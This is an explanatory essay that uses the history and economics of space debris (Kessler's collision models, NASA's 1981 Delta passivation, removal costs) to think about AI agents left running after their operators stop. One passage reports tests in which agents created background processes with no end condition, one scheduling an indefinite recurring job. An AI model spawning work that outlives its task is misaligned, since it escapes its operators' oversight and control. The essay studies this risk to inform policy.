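# Preventing or removing: what space debris teaches about AI agents left running after their operators stop

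## The comparison between space junk and abandoned AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, acting through tools such as email, code or payments. Space debris, or space junk, consists of the dead satellites, spent rocket stages and fragments that orbit the Earth. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and of computer science at Harvard, compared the two in "We Need to Control AI Agents Now", a July 2024 article in The Atlantic. An agent started for a short-term purpose can keep running after the person who started it has forgotten the purpose or is gone, much as a satellite keeps orbiting after its mission ends.

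That October, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), a podcast episode from the law and national security publication Lawfare, took the comparison further. Zittrain found the metaphor apt because "space junk begets more space junk": one collision leaves many fragments, each of which can cause another. He also saw space junk as a problem that nobody owns. He complained that there is no inventory of where people have built AI models into other systems, who did it and what they expected. For that reason he has for years compared such models to asbestos, which is useful when it is put into walls but very hard to find later.

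### Agents, operators and fleets

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) collects definitions of an agent that range from programs in which a language model's output controls the workflow to any entity that perceives its environment and acts on it. Zittrain prefers to think of three dials, each of which makes a system more agent-like as it is turned up. The first is autonomy, or being "autonomish", as he puts it, which means the user gives a general goal and the system works out the steps. The second is reach outside the sandbox, since an agent's words, unlike a chatbot's, can order a pizza or place a trade. He calls the third "set-it-and-forget-it".

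AI agents can be compared to space debris because they can keep running after their operators stop. Zittrain explains this with physics. In Aristotle's account a body stops when nobody pushes it, whereas in Newton's it keeps moving until something stops it. Most paid services fit Aristotle's account because the customer has to keep paying. Each bill is a chance to quit, and the payments leave a trail back to a person. An agent can run without these recurring payments, since its owner can buy ten years of computing in advance, the way people register a domain name for ten years, and walk away. Zittrain's nastiest example is a "curse", in which somebody spends $500 on an agent that harasses a named person wherever they appear online and continues long after the grudge has faded.

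An agent can also acquire this trait without anyone intending it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports tests in which agents given routine requests readily created background processes with no end condition. When one agent, Ash, contacted another, Flux, to compare notes on their projects, Flux scheduled a recurring job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. There is now a literature on the extreme case, agents that outlive their owners, including *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026).

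An agent's operator is the person or organisation that starts it, pays for it and can stop it. An abandoned agent still runs, or can still be triggered, though no one supervises it or needs its work. This includes an agent that has done nothing for a year but would start again when the next email arrives. A fleet is a group of many agents run by one operator or offered on one service.

Fleets can now be very large. Meta released its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026, and within about six weeks more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Muse browses the web, sends email, books travel and shops, and its average purchase is over $200. A version for small businesses "works in the background" (Meta, *The Future Is for Everyone*, 2026).

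A quarter of the people who set up a Muse use it daily. Many of the other 7.5 million or so may use it every week, and Osmonbekov gives no figure for people who have stopped, so these users' agents shouldn't be counted as abandoned. But Muse is free to consumers unless they want more computing or a better model, so most of them never receive the regular bill that Zittrain regards as a natural checkpoint. Meta bears the cost instead, and because Muse is expensive to run, the company has its own reason to switch off idle agents. The user and Meta therefore share the operator's role. The user starts the agent, Meta pays for most of it, and presumably either can end it.

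### Debris in orbit and the prediction of 1978

In its annual report on the space environment, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) defines space debris as all artificial objects, including fragments, that are in Earth orbit or re-entering the atmosphere and no longer function. Surveillance networks track about 40,000 objects, of which some 11,000 are working satellites, and ESA (2025) estimates that there are over 1.2 million debris objects larger than one centimetre.

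Debris lasts because only the thin upper atmosphere naturally slows it down, and the atmosphere gets thinner with height. Below 600 kilometres debris normally falls back within several years, according to NASA's *Frequently Asked Questions*; at 800 kilometres it often takes centuries, and above 1,000 kilometres a thousand years or more.

Small pieces of debris can destroy a satellite because they move so fast. *The Kessler Syndrome*, a 2010 conference paper by Kessler, Johnson and colleagues, puts the energy needed to shatter a satellite at 40 joules per gram of the satellite's mass. At 10 kilometres a second, a typical collision speed, a fragment with 1/1,250 of the satellite's mass carries that much energy, so an 800-gram fragment will destroy a one-tonne satellite. Tests indicated that such a break-up leaves 90 to 100 fragments big enough to destroy another satellite of the same size.

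Donald Kessler, the lead author, worked out collision rates for the asteroid belt at NASA in the 1960s, then wondered how long a miniature belt of man-made debris would take to form around the Earth. Few people worried about this. Kessler's *A Partial History of Orbital Debris* lists beliefs then common among the public and senior officials, including "Space is self-cleaning" and the notion that NORAD, the North American air defence command, was tracking every man-made object.

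In June 1978 Kessler and his colleague Burton Cour-Palais published *Collision frequency of artificial satellites*. They argued that more satellites mean more collisions, each collision produces fragments, and every fragment raises the chance of further collisions. Their model used a random sample of 125 objects to represent a catalogue of 3,866. Orbit therefore had a partial inventory by the 1970s, decades before the late 1990s, when Zittrain recalls tracking beginning. AI agents still have nothing like it. Kessler and Cour-Palais predicted that around the year 2000 random collisions between catalogued objects would become an important source of debris. After that the debris would grow exponentially "even though a zero net input may be maintained", that is, even if no more objects went up than came down. They added that early constraints on launches and operations could significantly delay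 the formation of this debris belt.

The press soon called this the Kessler syndrome, and the name has picked up meanings that Kessler rejects. In *The Kessler Syndrome*, Kessler (2009) explains that he never meant a cascade lasting days or months. He and his co-authors thought that at the densities of 2010, a significant change in small debris would take decades. According to ESA's 2026 report, break-ups other than collisions are still the dominant source of debris.

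### Stock and inflow

Forecasters who model debris start from sources, which add objects, and sinks, which take them away, as Metaculus' *Forecasting the Evolution of the Space Debris Population* sets out. The stock is the number of hazardous objects present. The inflow is the number added each year. Suppose that objects last L years on average, so that a fraction 1/L of the stock disappears every year. With stock N and inflow I, the yearly change is

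$$\frac{dN}{dt} = I - \frac{N}{L}$$

and the stock stops changing when N = I × L. It settles, in other words, at the yearly inflow times the average lifetime. If 100 objects arrive each year and last 20 years, the stock settles at 2,000. This is an illustration and not Kessler's own equation, and it leaves collisions out.

Someone who wants to reduce the stock to 1,000 can either collect half of the objects in one large effort or halve the inflow to 50 a year and collect none.

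| Years later | Collect half, once | Halve the inflow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 1,393 | 1,607 |
| 20 | 1,632 | 1,368 |
| 40 | 1,865 | 1,135 |
| 100 | 1,993 | 1,007 |

The collection reduces the stock immediately, but the stock then climbs back to 2,000 objects because the inflow hasn't changed. The lower inflow has no effect on the first day, but after about 14 years it leaves fewer objects than the collection does, and the stock eventually settles near 1,000 and stays there. Halving the average lifetime to 10 years leads to the same level, since 100 new objects a year × 10 years is also 1,000. A time limit on agents would shorten the lifetime, as would a deadline for bringing down old satellites.

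Comparing prevention with a single removal is a little unfair, because yearly removal could also hold the stock at 1,000. Collectors would have to take away 50 objects every year, forever. Halving the inflow prevents the same number from arriving. In this simple model, the long-run choice between preventing and removing therefore depends on which costs less per object.

Collisions complicate the example because, as Kessler points out, they produce debris in proportion to the square of the number of objects in orbit, while explosions and other older sources produce it in proportion to the number itself. With collisions included, the stock still settles, at some level between 2,000 and 4,000, if they add fewer than 25 new objects a year when the stock is 2,000. If they add more than 25, the stock never settles.

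### Five conditions

Prevention at source means acting before or during service so that no lasting hazard arises. Removal means finding and eliminating a hazard that already exists. Zittrain leans towards prevention. He says new technologies seem to have two phases, "too early to tell" and "too late to do anything about it". In October 2024, before Muse existed, he thought it was still early enough to label agents and to limit the number of steps they take before a person has to revive them.

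Whether he is right depends on facts about the hazard, and the comparison with orbit is useful only so far as those facts carry over. Prevention should beat removal to the extent that five conditions hold:

1. A few sources cause most of the hazard. Kessler found in the late 1970s that six launches of one rocket, the Delta, accounted for 20% of all catalogued objects. Where the sources are that concentrated, a change to one design or a rule for a few firms cuts much of the inflow. If everybody contributes a little, the rule has to reach everybody.

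2. Prevention is cheap. The cost falls on every satellite or agent, including the many that would never have caused trouble. If one agent in twenty ends up abandoned, a precaution applied to all of them has to cost less than a twentieth of what it takes to find and stop one abandoned agent. (This ignores the harm an agent does before anyone finds it, which would justify spending more.)

3. Removal is costly per item. Someone has to find the object, reach it and have the right to interfere with it, and any of these can be the expensive part. If a single command could clear away thousands of items at once, waiting to see which ones became a problem would be a sensible policy.

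4. The hazard lasts without upkeep. In the model this is the lifetime, L. A dead satellite at 1,000 kilometres needs no fuel and no money to stay where it is. Something that stops when a payment fails, or when nobody renews a password, has a short lifetime, and its stock stays small even at a high inflow.

5. The hazard multiplies by itself. Aerospace America's *If the COVID-19 models remind you of the Kessler Syndrome, they should* compares debris to a virus: each object that hits a victim creates more objects, which go on to hit more victims. Preventing one item then also prevents its descendants, and delay makes the eventual clean-up bigger. By 2009 the catalogue had grown to a little over three times its size in the 1978 study, and Kessler reckoned that the rate of catastrophic collisions had risen more than tenfold. But this condition favours prevention only while the stock is small.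 Past some point the objects already present produce new ones faster than they disappear, and then even an inflow of zero is not enough.

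## Exploding rocket stages and the remedy of 1981

Kessler's finding about the Delta rocket, the example behind the first of the five conditions, came from part-time work. In December 1977 the director of NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston agreed that Kessler could spend 10 to 20% of his time on debris, and Kessler's new boss held him to 10%. He had no access to a computer version of NORAD's catalogue of tracked objects, but John Gabbard at NORAD, who kept unofficial records of break-ups, helped him and taught him how the cataloguing worked. Kessler drew a random sample of 4% of the objects, looked up which rocket had launched each one, and from this found that the six launches accounted for 20% of the catalogue.

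NASA's chronology of the subject, *Orbital Debris* (Portree and Loftus, 1999), puts the sample at about 100 objects. Twenty Delta objects out of 100 would fit a true share of anywhere from about 12% to 28%, so the 20% is a rough figure. A fuller count bore it out. In April 1981 pieces of exploded Delta second stages made up about 27% of the 3,904 tracked objects outside the highest orbits, though by then one more explosion had added over 200 pieces. (Joseph Loftus, the chronology's co-author, was Kessler's main ally in Houston, so both histories come from people who took part.)

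Writers often cite this discovery alongside another figure, that 19 break-ups produced 42% of the catalogued debris. They usually trace it to the journal version of Kessler's *Sources of orbital debris and the projected environment for future spacecraft* (1980), which identified rocket explosions as the major source of the nearly 5,000 objects then under observation. The 42% is a share of debris only, and most of the 19 break-ups were explosions of spent stages. It is compatible with the 20% figure, which is the share of the whole catalogue, working satellites included, that came from six launches of one rocket.

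In 1979 Lubos Perek, a Czech astronomer who had headed the United Nations' outer space division, counted about 1,000 intact satellites and 3,500 tracked pieces of debris. The six Deltas' share, a fifth of those 4,500 objects, is about 900 pieces, or 150 for each Delta. The 19 events' share, 42% of the debris, is about 1,470 pieces, so the Deltas caused roughly three-fifths of it. An average of 150 pieces is plausible for a single explosion. The stage that launched the weather satellite NOAA 5, for example, broke into 159 trackable pieces, according to Portree and Loftus.

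Many people had blamed weapons tests. The Soviet Union was testing satellites that blew up beside their targets. In 1978 William Brown of the Hudson Institute, who had just testified to the Senate about Kessler's work, wrote to Kessler that "Russian killer satellites" were "killing the future of space". Portree and Loftus write that few people then suspected the American Deltas. They attribute about 6% of the debris tracked in 1983 to the Soviet weapons.

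Kessler showed that much of the debris came from one design, the Delta, which his own agency, NASA, controlled and which nobody wanted to explode. Gabbard's records already showed that stages exploded, and others later found the remedy. Stopping Soviet weapons tests would have taken a treaty, but NASA could change the Delta by itself. It could also do so without reducing launches, although one belief Kessler had to argue against was that controlling debris meant limiting the number of satellites.

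### From the briefing to the first burn

Loftus passed the Delta result to the NASA headquarters office that managed expendable rockets. The office commissioned the Battelle Institute, a research contractor, to review the whole subject. On 26 March 1979 Kessler briefed Christopher Kraft, the director in Houston, and his senior managers. Kraft had been sceptical in 1977, when the case was largely theoretical, but radar tests had since detected many objects missing from the catalogue. "We would be crazy not to continue," he now said. Kessler regards this as the order that created NASA's debris programme. Its first money, $70,000 from headquarters, arrived that October.

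None of this changed how the Delta flew. In September 1979 Kraft tried to get debris onto the agenda of NASA's management council, but John Yardley, the head of space transportation, struck it off. Loftus later explained that Yardley found the subject unpleasant, and he was also busy getting the Space Shuttle ready to fly. In his letter to Yardley, as Portree and Loftus quote it, Kraft mentioned the Delta's unusually large contribution but conceded that the existing debris did not "warrant any immediate changes to our current mission planning".

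On 27 January 1981 another stage exploded over Antarctica, breaking into more than 200 trackable pieces. It had launched the satellite Landsat 3 almost three years earlier. Three days after the explosion, Gabbard and a NORAD colleague, Preston Landry, telephoned Kessler. Loftus had Kessler write a memo, which went to headquarters. In March Joseph Mahon, the director of expendable rockets, sent a directive to the Goddard Space Flight Center, which ran the Delta programme.

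Kessler recalls that Mahon asked for action to make explosions less likely, while Portree and Loftus describe a call for an investigation. Mahon does not order a burn in either account. In May, Goddard asked the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, to find out why its stages were exploding. By August the engineers understood enough for NASA to start emptying the stages informally. NASA made the practice official in 1982, the year McDonnell Douglas published its report.

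Two years therefore passed between Kraft's briefing and Mahon's directive, and the remedy then took about five months. Acting in 1979 wouldn't have prevented the explosion of January 1981, because that stage had been in orbit since March 1978. But Deltas that flew during the delay left more second stages in orbit with propellant in them, and nobody could go back and empty them.

### Why leftover propellant bursts a stage

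Delta second stages typically shut down with over 100 kilograms of propellant still on board, according to Spaceflight101's *50-Year Old Rocket Stage Involved in Orbital Debris Event*. The propellant consisted of a fuel and an oxidiser that ignite on contact, stored in a single tank with a wall between them. After the stage released its satellite, only that wall kept the two from mixing and exploding.

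Sunlight slowly weakened the wall. Many of the stages were in sun-synchronous orbits, which keep the lighting on the ground below the same from one pass to the next. There the Sun can heat a stage for long periods, raising the pressure in the tank until the wall gives way. In other orbits a stage passes through the Earth's shadow around 14 times a day, so its metal repeatedly expands and shrinks and may crack. The propellants are also corrosive. This damage takes months or years, and it continues even if everyone on the ground has forgotten the stage.

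McDonnell Douglas gave this explanation, and Anz-Meador still considers it the most likely in *Root Cause Classification of Breakup Events 1961-2018*, a NASA study of why satellites and rocket stages break up. But no single cause fits every Delta breakup. Large hulks survived the explosions, and stages with more propellant left didn't reliably produce more debris, which suggests that the two liquids mixed poorly and only a little of them burned. Benz, Kays and colleagues (1989) compared the energy of the debris from the Delta and the European Ariane with the energy an explosion could have released. They concluded that a chemical explosion and a simple pressure burst were both possible.

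A tank with no propellant and no pressure can't explode in either way, so engineers didn't have to settle the question. Passivation means emptying the tanks and discharging the batteries of a spent stage or satellite so that it can't explode. On the Delta, the procedure first disabled the explosive charges that let controllers destroy a rocket if it strays off course. The stage then burned its remaining propellant while moving clear of the satellite it had just released. Alternatively, it could start its main engine, hold the propellant valves open for a minute and vent its nitrogen jets for five minutes.

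The histories don't give a dollar cost for this, but it can't have been high. The engine and leftover propellant were already in orbit, and the work took minutes. In 1983 an Air Force advisory panel listed venting spent tanks among the measures that cause no significant hardship or expense. *Orbiting Debris*, a 1990 paper from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, says, however, that the burden of such measures depends on the design of the stage or satellite, and it expresses that burden as the satellite weight a mission gives up to make room for them. A stage that needs extra valves or batteries has to carry them on every flight, whereas the Delta could restart an engine it already had.

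### The Delta's record after 1981

Kessler reported in 1993 that no Delta second stage launched after 1981 had exploded. The Delta and its successor, the Delta II, no longer fly, so their record is complete. Anz-Meador divides that record at Delta 155, the first flight to use the new procedure.

| | Flights 34–154, before the change | Flights 155–381, after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Known break-ups | 10 | 2 |
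| Share of flights | 9% | 1% |
| Catalogued debris | 1,786 | 34 |
| Debris still in orbit in July 2018 | 1,073 | 2 |

Kessler's "none" has become two minor break-ups, which hardly changes the result, because the later flights would have had about 20 at the old rate. The earlier flights left about 15 catalogued pieces each on average, while the later ones left one piece for every six or seven flights. The later stages have also had enough time to fail. According to Spaceflight101, most of the severe Delta explosions happened between two and 35 months after launch, and the vented stages have had far longer than that.

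The exception was a stage launched in 1975 that exploded 191 months later, in 1991. NASA had known how to prevent such explosions since 1981, but the procedure required a stage that could still take commands and fire its engine, and this one had been dead since the 1970s. In terms of the stock and inflow model, NASA had almost eliminated the inflow of explosive stages but had not reduced the stock already in orbit.

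Some explosions also stayed hidden for decades. A Delta stage was launched in 1968, and trackers added 17 pieces of it to the catalogue nearly 50 years later. Spaceflight101 guessed that something small had recently hit it. Anz-Meador dates the event to November 1973, which would make it the first known break-up of a Delta second stage. If that date is right, the debris went unnoticed for some four decades, and Kessler's sample could not have included it, because his attribution could cover only catalogued objects.

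### Japan, Europe and the directive of 1988

Japan built rockets derived from the Delta. Loftus suggested that Japan's space agency adopt the same procedure, and the agency did so after he briefed it in 1985. When Kessler wrote in 1993, no Japanese upper stage had exploded in orbit.

Europe changed its practice after one of its own rocket stages exploded. On 13 November 1986 the third stage of the Ariane rocket that had put the French satellite SPOT 1 into orbit blew up at an altitude of about 800 kilometres, leaving more fragments than any earlier break-up on record. Nicholas Johnson, an analyst who worked with Kessler's team, had already suspected that Ariane stages were exploding, but most of them flew on long elliptical orbits close to the equator, where American radars could hardly see the pieces. The director general of ESA happened to be visiting NASA's administrator that week, and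 Loftus got the news to him there. ESA set up a working group on debris, and at a conference in Houston in May 1987 NASA shared its procedures for keeping spent stages from exploding.

Ariane's stage burned hydrogen and oxygen, which don't ignite on contact, and its engineers had several possible causes for the explosions, including a leak that deformed the dividing wall and metal fatigue in the hydrogen tank. They applied the same remedy anyway. Starting with the launch of SPOT 2, the stage turned itself around after releasing its last satellite and permanently opened its oxygen vent and then a valve on the hydrogen tank. Anz-Meador reports that no more Ariane stages exploded in orbit once every flight followed the procedure. Ariane 5 was the first launcher with passivation among its original design requirements.

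A large, visible explosion prompted the change in both the American and the European case. NASA already had Kessler's figures when the Landsat 3 stage blew up, and it had been emptying its own stages for five years by the time of the Ariane explosion.

The American directive came last. In July 1987 officials briefed NASA's administrator on debris, mainly because the planned space station would need shielding and NASA had no radar data on fragments about a centimetre across. NASA then drafted a statement for the national space policy that President Reagan signed on 11 February 1988. The statement committed all American space sectors to seek to minimise the creation of debris. Kessler saw the directive as a milestone in an existing programme, though some people date the whole effort from its signing. The chronology supports Kessler, since the Delta had by then been flying with the remedy for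 more than six years.

Russia's Proton rocket programme knew how to prevent explosions in orbit but delayed the remedy. The rocket's fourth stage carried two small motors that settled its fuel before a restart, then dropped them in orbit. Like the Delta, these motors held propellants that ignite on contact, separated by a shared wall. Engineers identified the problem in 1992 and modified the stage, but the programme chose to use up its stock of old motors, and the last pair flew in 2012. Anz-Meador counts 50 explosions of these motors. Another 34 are still intact in orbit, and the risk of an explosion peaks about 11 years after launch but remains appreciable for up to 27 years.

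A class of Soviet military satellites had a different fault. They carried explosives that went off on command, or automatically if the satellite lost contact with the ground. At least 18 of the first 31 broke up, and engineers attributed all of these break-ups to accidental loss of contact. The Soviet Union ended the problem by removing the explosives in 1983, and none of the later satellites is known to have broken up. The fault lay in a device meant to destroy a satellite automatically when it lost contact with its operator. A compulsory shutdown for AI agents would work in roughly the same way. Such a shutdown needs to tolerate a brief loss of contact, and it has to end the agent without leaving problems behind.

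Passivation hasn't ended all explosions, because old stages remain in orbit and new designs bring new faults. ESA's *About space debris* counts more than 560 break-ups since 1961 and links only seven to collisions. An empty stage also stays in orbit as a large object unless its operator brings it down, so it can still be involved in the collisions Kessler predicted in 1978.

### Whether anyone compared the cost of removal

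The record doesn't show anyone comparing the cost of a burn with the cost of a clean-up before the remedy of 1981, though some people did mention removal. David Brooks, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, wrote in 1976 that cleaning up debris was too expensive, but his alternative was thicker spacecraft walls. A 1977 NASA report on solar power stations in orbit recommended considering the trade-off between limiting new debris and removing it later, and Kraft wrote in 1979 that a "space cleanup" might become desirable while such stations were being built. Portree and Loftus record no prices in any of these cases.

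Removal would probably have been difficult. In October 1979, NASA engineers and Department of Energy contractors discussed retrieving American nuclear-powered satellites, seven of which were in low orbits. The Shuttle, which had not yet flown, could have reached only three, and only with extra propulsion kits.

Almost a year after NASA began venting the Delta, its first large conference on debris recommended a detailed analysis of the cost and effectiveness of control methods. The proceedings, *Orbital Debris*, put off evaluating such methods until researchers had more data on small fragments. Estimates of removal costs had appeared by 1989, and a year later the Office of Technology Assessment judged some removal methods "prohibitively expensive". Its general conclusion in *Orbiting Debris*, that limiting new debris is usually cheaper, compares prevention with the damage debris does to working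 spacecraft, not with removal. NASA emptied the stages in 1981 because they were exploding and it had an easy way to stop them, and the comparison with the cost of removal is a later interpretation.

The later reading seems correct. The Federation of American Scientists' *How do you clean up 170 million pieces of space junk?* gives estimates of about $4,000 to $60,000 per kilogram for a tug that catches a large object and steers it back into the atmosphere. An empty Delta second stage weighed around 800 kilograms, based on an early version, so removing one would cost $3 million to $48 million. About one unvented stage in eleven exploded, and nobody could tell in advance which it would be, so preventing one explosion by removal would have meant removing all eleven, at a cost of $35 million to $530 million. Venting would have required eleven burns of a few minutes each. After an explosion,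 a tug would have had to chase 150 or more fragments, each in its own orbit.

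## When stopping launches is no longer enough

NASA's fix for the Delta reduced the inflow of debris, and the most drastic measure of that kind would be to stop launching altogether. J.-C. Liou and Nicholas Johnson simulated this in *Earth Satellite Population Instability*, the manuscript of an article that *Science* published in January 2006. Liou modelled debris at NASA's Johnson Space Center, and Johnson was the analyst who had suspected the Ariane stages in the 1980s.

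Liou and Johnson used LEGEND, a NASA program that simulates low Earth orbit (200 to 2,000 kilometres up), and counted objects of 10 centimetres or more. They assumed that nobody launched anything after December 2004 and that no operator moved an old satellite out of orbit. At each step, the program calculates the probability that an object will explode or hit another, then draws a random number to determine whether it does. Because each run depends on chance, they simulated the next 200 years 50 times and averaged the results.

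In the simulations, the total hardly changes until about 2055, because fragments from new collisions replace the debris that falls back. After that, fragments accumulate faster than old debris falls, so the total rises even with no new launches. The simulations average 18 collisions over 200 years, about 11 of which shatter a satellite or rocket stage. About 60% of these shattering collisions happen at altitudes between 900 and 1,000 kilometres. The number of objects there more than triples and the chance of a collision rises tenfold, roughly matching Kessler's rule that collision risk grows with the square of the number of objects.

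New explosions can't explain the rise, because in the simulation they die out within a few decades as the old stages age. But fragments of past explosions stay in orbit and collide with other objects. In January 2005 a 31-year-old American rocket stage collided with a piece of a Chinese stage that had exploded almost five years earlier.

Liou and Johnson concluded that bringing satellites down after their missions would slow the growth of debris, but that only removing large objects already in orbit could stop it. They knew of no removal technique that was both technically feasible and affordable.

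### A threshold in the stock

The stock and inflow model shows how debris can grow with no launches once it includes collisions. Suppose that objects last 20 years on average, as before, and that collisions add new objects in proportion to the square of the stock. With invented numbers, the yearly change is

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = I - \frac{N}{20} + 0.000002\,N^2$$

If nobody launches anything, I is zero and only the last two terms matter.

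| Stock | Objects that fall back each year | Objects that collisions add | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 200 | −300 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 800 | −200 |
| 25,000 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 0 |
| 30,000 | 1,500 | 1,800 | +300 |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 3,200 | +1,200 |

The threshold is 25,000 objects. Below it, the stock shrinks once launches stop. At 30,000, the stock grows by 300 a year even with no launches, so no rule about new satellites can stop the growth. Removing just over 5,000 objects would bring the stock below the threshold, and drag would then keep shrinking it. A single large collection had no lasting effect in the original model, but here it makes a permanent difference, provided that launches stay at zero.

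If nobody acts for ten years, the 30,000 objects become about 34,500, and the number to remove rises from 5,000 to roughly 9,500. The threshold can also fall. Scientific American describes how carbon dioxide cools and thins the upper atmosphere, so debris stays in orbit longer. If the average lifetime rose from 20 years to 25, the threshold in this example would drop to 20,000.

Above the threshold, measures that apply only to new objects no longer stop the growth, but removal isn't the only remedy. With 30,000 objects in orbit, preventing one collision in six would also stop the growth, without removing any of them. Abandoned AI agents would have a threshold like this only if they started other agents faster than the existing ones stopped.

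The example exaggerates the speed of the process. In it, every fragment can itself shatter, so the stock reaches infinity within 36 years. In orbit, most fragments come from satellites and rocket stages, which are limited in number.

### Where low orbit is already past it

In 2001, Kessler and Anz-Meador tried to calculate two thresholds in *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit*. Above the lower threshold, a region is "unstable", and collisions increase the number of fragments until it settles at a higher level. Above the upper threshold, the region is in "runaway", and the number never settles. They found that much of low orbit was unstable even if nobody added any debris, and thought some regions might be slightly above the runaway threshold.

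Lewis and Kessler, in *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit*, repeated the calculation in 2025 with data from later collisions. (Hugh Lewis is a debris researcher who was then at the University of Southampton.) Their runaway condition amounts to

$$N_i\,\sigma_f\,V \int S_1\,dt = 1$$

N<sub>i</sub> is the number of intact satellites and stages above a given altitude, σ<sub>f</sub> is the area within which a fragment hits one of them, and V is the average speed at which fragments meet them, about 7.5 kilometres a second. The integral is the density of dangerous fragments from one break-up, added up over the time they take to fall. The product of these is the average number of further break-ups that one break-up causes. If it is below one, each chain of collisions dies out. The number is higher where the air is thin, because fragments take longer to fall, and when satellites are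 bigger, because they are easier to hit.

In February 1999 the same method had put the region between about 800 and 1,000 kilometres above the runaway threshold. By March 2025 there were over 12,000 intact objects below 1,020 kilometres, and almost every altitude between 520 and 1,000 kilometres was at or above the threshold. The number of satellites had grown in the meantime, while the thresholds had barely changed.

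In a 2009 passage that Gizmodo quotes, Kessler concluded that models and test data had shown the environment to be unstable, so an attempt to stop the growth of small debris by "eliminating sources of past debris will likely fail". That includes emptying tanks, which had worked in 1981.

Both thresholds assume that operators keep the number of intact objects constant by replacing the ones they lose, so "runaway" here predicts what happens if launches continue, whereas Liou and Johnson assumed no new launches. The 2025 calculation also assumes that satellites never maneuver to avoid collisions. Thousands of SpaceX's Starlink satellites do, and Lewis has since written that the result was probably too pessimistic for that reason.

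### Five large objects a year

If debris also has to be removed, the next step is to decide which objects to take and how many. In *Active Debris Removal*, a 2011 conference paper, Liou simulates a future in which launches continue at a regular rate and 90% of satellites and rocket stages follow the usual disposal rules, and the amount of debris still grows. Removing two objects a year from 2020 slows the growth, and removing five keeps the total roughly level for 200 years.

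Trackers follow tens of thousands of objects, but removing five is enough because Liou picked those with the highest product of mass and collision probability. These are dead satellites and spent stages weighing from one to more than eight tonnes, and each could break into thousands of fragments. Five wouldn't be enough without the 90% compliance, so the removals supplement prevention and can't replace it.

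The targets for removal are concentrated in a few designs, as the explosions were. Liou counted 268 stages of three Soviet-designed rockets on nearly circular orbits below 1,100 kilometres, with a combined mass of about 500 tonnes, or a fifth of the total mass in low orbit. But these stages are already in orbit, so changing the design won't help. Many targets tumble, some at one turn a minute or more, and a removal craft would have to stop the tumbling before towing them. Some stages still have propellant in pressurised tanks and could explode during capture.

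### Removal and prevention in dollars

Two NASA studies have since examined the economics of removing debris. The first, *Cost and Benefit Analysis of Orbital Debris Remediation* (Colvin, Karcz and Wusk, 2023), estimated what debris costs American satellite operators and how much various clean-up methods would save them. Removing the 50 most worrying large objects would save only about $3.5 million in the first year, because collisions between such objects are rare. Removing 100,000 pieces between one and ten centimetres in size would save $23 million. The savings grow every year in both cases. Lasers that push small debris out of orbit might pay for themselves in under a decade, while towing down the large objects might take up to three decades to recover its cost, even on favourable assumptions about cost.

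*Cost and Benefit Analysis of Mitigating, Tracking, and Remediating Orbital Debris* (Locke, Colvin and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to operators worldwide and added prevention and tracking. The researchers simulated 30 years with three debris models and divided each measure's benefit by its cost.

| Measure | Benefit per dollar over 30 years |
|---|---|
| Removing 50 large objects | $0.10 to $10 |
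| Removing centimetre-sized debris with lasers | up to $100 |
| Nudging large debris away from predicted collisions | up to $300 |
| Bringing dead satellites down within 15 years, not 25 | $20 to $750 |
| Shielding satellites against 3-millimetre debris | $0 to $1,000 |
| Measuring orbits more precisely before a predicted near miss | above $1, up to more than $100 |

Locke and colleagues conclude from these ratios that cleaning up debris can return as much per dollar as prevention, and sometimes more. They even suggest that passivation may return less than nudging. This doesn't necessarily count against the 1981 decision, because stages were exploding often then and emptying them cost little.

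The figure of $300 for nudging looks wrong. Nudging uses a laser on the ground or in orbit to push a dead object slightly when another dead object is about to hit it. According to the study's own chapter on nudging, the cheapest system would cost $360 million to build and $15 million a year to run, or $810 million over 30 years, and the highest net benefit would be about $3.5 billion. Those numbers imply a benefit of roughly $5 per dollar. Nudging may still be worthwhile, but it is far from the best preventive measure.

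Even in its best case, $10, removing large objects does worse than faster disposal does in its worst case, $20. But prevention doesn't always do better. At least one of the three models gave a benefit of zero or less for the existing 25-year limit on dead satellites, and the value of shielding depends almost entirely on which model is right about millimetre-sized debris. Locke and colleagues say that nobody has validated their models, and they don't claim to know which values within the ranges are likely.

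The 30-year horizon also matters because the large objects stay in orbit far longer. Locke and colleagues expect the net benefit of removing the 50 objects, on their optimistic estimate, to triple between year 30 and year 50. But they don't discount future benefits, which makes every slow investment look better. The studies therefore can't settle whether removal is worth it over Liou's 200 years. They do show that, on a timescale relevant to today's operators, the cheap and certain gains come mostly from getting new satellites down quickly.

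### What a removal costs and who has to agree

The 50 objects average about 5.2 tonnes each. Objects this heavy may need a controlled re-entry, in which a tug steers them towards an empty stretch of ocean. At the earlier price of $4,000 to $60,000 per kilogram, one removal would cost $21 million to $310 million. Locke and colleagues put the benefit to all operators at $22 million to $200 million over 30 years. Five such removals a year, the number Liou proposed, would cost about $100 million to $1.6 billion annually.

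These are estimates for a mature service with reusable tugs, and the first missions cost far more per kilogram. In 2020 ESA signed an €86 million contract with the Swiss company ClearSpace to bring down a discarded rocket part of about 112 kilograms. That is over €750,000 per kilogram, although much of the money pays for developing the technology. In 2023, before the mission could fly, other debris apparently hit the rocket part, and ESA later chose one of its own small satellites as the target instead. In 2024 an inspection craft from the Japanese company Astroscale flew to within about 15 metres of a dead Japanese rocket stage, but didn't try to remove it.

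In October 2026, *Space Sustainability* still described ClearSpace as aiming to set a precedent for removing large, long-lived debris. The Secure World Foundation's *Conducting a National Active Debris Removal Mission* says the United States has fallen behind other nations and calls for a US removal mission.

Money for removal is scarce partly because nobody gains enough from it to pay for it alone. *Space Sustainability* makes the same point about prevention, where an operator pays the full cost of a cleaner design but shares the benefit with competitors who contribute nothing. Locke and colleagues find that about 95% of the risk from the 50 large objects falls on military satellites and civil ones such as weather satellites, so governments are the most likely customers for removal.

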